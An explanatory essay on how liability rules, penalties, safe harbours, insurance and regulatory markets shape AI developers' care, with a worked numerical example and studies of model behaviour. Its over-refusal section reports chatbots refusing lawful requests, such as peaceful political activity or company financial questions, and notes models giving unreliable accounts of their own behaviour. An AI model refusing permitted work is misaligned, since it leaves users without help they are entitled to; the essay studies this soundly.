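If the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, the developer has a reason not to look very hard. Economists have studied such side effects for decades, mostly in drivers and factories. Their theory predicts that a company will take sensible care whether it must pay for all the harm it causes or only when it was careless. Very large penalties can drive useful products off the market, and a company that can satisfy the law with paperwork may do nothing else. The evidence on AI developers fits some of these predictions, but it rarely shows that a law caused the developers' behavior.

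### Strict liability and negligence

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules change the behaviour of people who might cause accidents. Strict liability corresponds to an outcome guarantee whose penalty equals the harm, and negligence corresponds to a best-efforts duty.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, models a company that spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this total. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so its own cost is also x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence, the company also chooses x* if courts require that level, because it would have to pay for any accident if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

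Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they encourage. Even a careful taxi driver sometimes hits a pedestrian. Under negligence, the driver doesn't pay for that accident, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the driver does pay, so fares rise to cover the expected injuries and people take fewer taxis.

Courts also need different information. They only have to measure the harm under strict liability, but under negligence they have to know the best level of care and how much care the company took. Shavell points out that a court can't readily observe how often a driver checks the mirror, so the driver has little legal reason to check it often enough. A court could establish whether a developer ran a safety test, but not how hard its engineers thought about the results.

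American law often applies a standard close to negligence even when the standard is called strict liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that victims of a badly designed product generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts also tend to reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers this restriction a mistake. The restriction would be a serious obstacle to strict liability for chatbots because they are widely used.

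### A product worth $8 million

Suppose a company can sell an AI product for $8 million, which is what it is worth to customers. The product may harm other people, and the company can choose among three levels of care. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Standard | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
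| Maximal | 6 | 3 | 9 | −1 |

Standard care is best for society. Maximal care costs another 4 and prevents only 1 of harm. What the company does depends on the rule:

| Rule | Company's cost with no care | With standard care | With maximal care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all harm | 10 | 6 | 9 | Standard care; the company pays for the remaining harm of 4 |
| Pay for harm only if careless | 10 | 2 | 6 | Standard care; victims bear the 4 |
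| Pay three times the harm | 30 | 14 | 15 | The company withdraws the product |
| File a document costing 0.5, with no other liability | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | The document and no care; victims bear 10 |

Under the triple penalty, even the cheapest option costs more than the product earns, so society loses a product with a net benefit of 2. Under the document requirement, the company sells the product and keeps 7.5, although society would have been better off without it.

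A negligence rule also keeps some products on the market that should be withdrawn. If the product were worth only 5, and care and the remaining harm together cost 6, a careful company would still earn 3 by selling it, because it would pay for the care but not for the remaining harm. A company that had to pay for all harm would withdraw the product.

A vague standard can lead companies to take too much care. Shavell shows that they tend to do this when courts misjudge how careful they were. Suppose a careless company pays three times the harm, and courts wrongly find a company with standard care careless half the time. Standard care then costs the company 2 for the care itself plus half of 12 in damages, or 8. If courts never make this mistake about maximal care, maximal care costs only 6, so the company chooses it even though society ends up worse off. For a chatbot, maximal care might mean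 refusing every question about children's medicine.

These results depend on the assumptions that the company knows the risks, cares only about its average profit, and can pay any judgment. They also depend on the assumptions that every victim sues and proves the cause, that lawsuits are free, and, except in the last example, that courts set and apply the right standard of care.

The example also assumes that victims are strangers who can't protect themselves. Customers who knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant would avoid the dirty ones, so the owners would keep their kitchens clean even without liability. However, parents who use a chatbot seldom know how often it gets medicine doses wrong, or how it compares with its competitors. They can also reduce the risk by checking the packet. If the company had to compensate them even if they didn't check, they would have less financial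 reason to do so, which is why courts often reduce or deny compensation to careless victims.

### Companies that can't pay and harms that nobody can trace

Suppose the expected harm of 10 comes from a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, and standard care cuts the chance to 0.4%. A start-up with assets of $100 million can't lose more than that. It expects to pay 1 in damages if it takes no care, and a total of 2.4 if it takes standard care (0.4 in damages plus 2 for the care). It therefore takes no care, even though it is strictly liable for the whole disaster.

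Standard care would be worthwhile for the company under strict liability only if it had assets of more than about $333 million. Under negligence, $200 million would be enough, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. This is an advantage of negligence, but neither rule does much to deter a start-up with almost no assets.

Harms that nobody can trace have a similar effect. Victims of a scam written with a chatbot usually won't know which chatbot the criminal used. If victims trace only a quarter of the harm to the company, it expects to pay 2.5 if it takes no care and 3 if it takes standard care, including the cost of that care, so it will take no care.

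Shavell solves this by setting damages at the harm divided by the probability that the company is held liable. If victims trace one harm in four, the company should pay four times the harm in each case they trace. The triple penalty in the example would be right if victims traced a third of the harm. A fine several times larger than the harm can therefore be appropriate, but it is too high for harms that are easy to notice and trace, such as a chatbot publicly posting an insult.

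A court may also know that one of several companies caused a harm but not which one. Traditionally, a victim must show that a particular company was more than 50% likely to be responsible, so if five chatbot providers were equally likely, none would be liable. Courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to its likelihood of being responsible, which here would be a fifth of the damages. That restores the incentive to take care if the court can estimate the shares properly.

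Process duties are most useful in these situations because an inspector can enforce them before anyone is hurt. But the inspector has to check the company's care as well as its document. If the company can pass inspection only by taking standard care, it spends 2.5 and the expected harm falls to 4.

### Do strict rules make models refuse too much?

A developer that faces a large penalty for a forbidden answer and none for an unnecessary refusal is likely to refuse more than the law requires. China's rules are the best place to look for this effect, because they ban listed political content outright and their test only weakly penalises refusing to discuss any one lawful subject.

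In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, varying only the cities and the name of the government in each request. Four leading Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One of them, Kimi, outlined a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

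The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anybody, even though they could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests as not mobilising anyone. The fourth refused to classify some requests.

A one-sided penalty would produce this pattern, since a broad filter is cheaper and safer for the company than a precise one. Liu and colleagues consider that a possible explanation but can't separate it from the effects of training data or general safety training. Chinese regulation can't easily explain why American models showed a smaller version of the same gap, refusing 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

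The gap also varies widely between models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving the kind of claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the 19 models tested had a gap of less than 10 percentage points.

Filters can block questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company. The company's annual report, which the models had to read, quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Only 18 of 23,736 attempts across eight Chinese models ended in such refusals, but an analyst who needed the company's revenue would have had to use another model.

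Chinese models aren't cautious about everything. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (China) | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (China) | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B (United States) | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B (India) | 40.70% | 11.70% |

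Across all 21 models, the rate of over-refusal was almost unrelated to the rate of unsafe answers. Qwen had low rates of both, which shows that a model can be safe without over-refusing. Meta released the Llama model before any American state had a law like SB 53, so the model's refusals probably had more to do with company policy than with a legal duty. For example, Llama refused to help create a website for "debatable content" with a focus on free speech. These are small, fairly old models, and the results may not apply to the largest chatbots.

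Refusals also spread to places where the restrictive law doesn't apply. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from American and Chinese companies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States. The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that allow free speech, and 34% of requests for those criticising governments that restrict it. The Board says it doesn't know the cause. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but this isn't good evidence of the cause because models often give unreliable explanations of their own behaviour.

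Refusals can fall even as legal duties increase. The Future of Free Speech, in a report published by FIRE, found that six major chatbots refused more than 40% of 268 prompts on controversial but lawful subjects in 2024 and about 25% a year later. Customers dislike unnecessary refusals, and that commercial pressure may matter more than a duty with little enforcement.

### Which products have companies held back?

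Companies have withheld AI products for legal reasons, but the clearest cases involve laws on competition and privacy. In June 2026 Apple said it wouldn't bring its Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU for now. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Apple has an interest in blaming a law it dislikes. The law also doesn't require Siri's answers to be true or safe. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports similar delays caused by privacy law.

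Sometimes a regulator, rather than the developer, takes a product off the market. Coglianese and Crum cite the Italian data protection authority, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Users lost access just as they would have if the company had withdrawn the product, but we can learn little from the ban about how developers respond to incentives.

Character Technologies, the company in the Florida chatbot lawsuit, is closer to the example. In late 2025, while facing lawsuits over children's deaths, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and said it was responding partly to questions from regulators. Newsom had predicted that AB 1064 would exclude minors from chatbots. This company excluded them from its main product without that law, which makes his prediction more plausible, although a company with such a poor safety record may have had more reason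 to withdraw than a maker of homework tutors.

None of these cases cleanly tests an outcome guarantee on what a model writes. The EU's ban on sexual images may do so, but it took effect only on 2 December 2026.

### Do enforceable frameworks lead companies to promise less?

When a state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, the company has a reason to remove its most demanding promises. The three leading American developers have all rewritten their frameworks since the start of 2025, but only one loosened its promises after SB 53 became law.

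OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, three months before the EU code appeared and five months before Newsom signed SB 53. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, which OpenAI said it would address through its other policies. Neither law could have made the April version enforceable at the time, although OpenAI may have expected some regulation. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by reading an ambiguous passage narrowly.

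**Google DeepMind** broadened its framework in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53. It added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and extended its treatment of models that might resist human control. The company said the update built on experience with earlier versions and work with outside experts. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four compulsory risks in the EU code, published two months earlier. The code may have influenced the change, but the company was already researching manipulation before the code came out.

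Anthropic made the most striking change in February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for a dangerous model. The new version dropped the general promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, separated Anthropic's own commitments from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead, that some safeguards needed collective action, and that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous. It didn't cite the risk of fines as a reason.

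Companies have little reason to admit that fear of liability led them to weaken a promise, so their explanations don't rule that out. But Anthropic's argument about competitors would make sense without SB 53, and OpenAI gave itself a similar exception before the law existed. The maximum fine of $1 million is also too small to matter much to companies of this size. A lawsuit that uses the framework as evidence, or a court order delaying a release, would be a more serious threat.

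Anthropic's two documents from around the start of 2026 are better evidence than the sequence of versions. By Gallagher's account, the framework it published to comply with SB 53 was much thinner than the voluntary policy it still had at the time, so it promised less in the document that the state could enforce. The theory predicts this, but it is only one case, and a company may write down only what a statute requires and leave the rest to other documents.

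Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for rules that would bind competitors too. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety. A shared rule would weaken the argument that caution only helps competitors. If the government set the rule's minimum requirements, companies couldn't avoid them by promising less.

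### Small companies and open models

Paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. The South Korean news article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimate that keeping one high-risk AI system compliant with the EU Act costs €29,300 a year. That would be about 6% of revenue for a start-up with sales of €500,000, but negligible for a company the size of Google. The estimate covers systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, not general-purpose models. The main duties for stand-alone systems of this kind don't start until December 2027.

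The American laws on catastrophic risk largely avoid this problem by reserving their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. But liability deters small companies least, because they can't pay for a disaster. A start-up that trains a dangerous model may therefore escape both the main process duties and most of the financial pressure to be careful. So far, the cost of training the most capable models has limited this gap, since few companies can spend that much without large revenues or investors.

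If developers that publish their models' weights had to pay for everything strangers do with a model, they could owe enormous sums for a product they give away, and many would stop publishing. But someone who runs a model at home leaves no log with the developer, and a victim might never learn which model the criminal used, so the developer might expect to pay almost nothing. A strict rule could therefore deter well-known companies that are easy to sue while barely affecting an anonymous publisher.

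Open models can also spread one country's restrictions to others. Liu and colleagues note that a filter on a company's own service affects only that service, while a refusal built into the weights is copied with the model. The financial study, for example, got answers to all 20 test questions from Kimi K2.6 through another company's service, but cautions that Kimi's own service might have blocked some. A small company that builds on an open model may therefore inherit refusals that no law in its own country requires, and have to pay to remove them.

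### Can a mixture of duties work better?

*Safe harbours* protect a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. Stoica proposes them for companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. This would address a weakness of liability. A company's own records can help a victim prove that it knew about a danger, so without protection the company might prefer not to keep them.

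Suppose the law in the example imposed the triple penalty but charged companies that reported and fixed problems only for the actual harm. A company with standard care would then pay 6 in total and keep the product on the market, as long as reporting cost less than 2. But if the 0.5 document were enough to escape all liability, the company would buy it and take no care. A legislature that adopts a safe harbour should therefore require evidence of actual care.

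Compulsory insurance could improve the incentives of companies that can't pay for a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such companies won't buy enough cover voluntarily, because it would cover losses they would never have to pay. It cites studies of environmental liability which found strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

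For the start-up with assets of $100 million, a fair premium against the $1 billion disaster would be 10 with no care and 4 with standard care. It would spend 2 on care to save 6 on the premium, and still make a profit of 2. This works only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it couldn't, an insured company would have no financial reason to take care. The insurer would expect this and charge 10, and the company would withdraw a product worth having. Insurers would also struggle to estimate the chance of an AI disaster that has never happened, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them too.

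*Numerical risk limits* would stop companies from choosing their own thresholds. If every developer had to meet the same number, a company that published a precise limit, as xAI did, would no longer be at a disadvantage to companies that stayed vague.

However, the government would have to choose the cap on expected harm well. With a cap of 4, the company in the example would take standard care. With a cap of 3, it would take maximal care and still make a profit of 2, but society would lose 1 overall. With a cap of 2, it couldn't sell the product. A regulator that knows less than the developer about risks and costs could easily make an error of this size, and it would also need a reliable way to measure the risk.

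Hadfield and Clark propose *regulatory markets*, in which the government would set outcomes and private regulators would choose the methods for achieving them. The outcomes could include a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars. The government would license private regulators that could show their methods achieved those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations.

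Outcome guarantees are attractive because governments often lack the knowledge to prescribe methods. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule that forbids developers to use racial data. A model can still discriminate through postcodes, and the rule could prevent its developer from detecting this. Private regulators competing for business would have a reason to invent better methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. They could also hold licences in several countries, so companies would not have to deal with a separate system in each.

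But the AI companies would be the private regulators' customers. Suppose one regulator insists on standard care, which costs a company 2, and another accepts the document that costs 0.5. If both charge the same fee, a company saves 1.5 by choosing the lenient regulator. The strict one therefore loses business unless the government notices that the lenient one's clients cause harm of 10 instead of 4 and revokes its licence. The government could do this for fraud, because it can count cases every month. Hadfield and Clark, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively when they wrote the proposal, accept that it won't work in all circumstances. Rare catastrophes are probably the hardest case, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have a perfect record for years.
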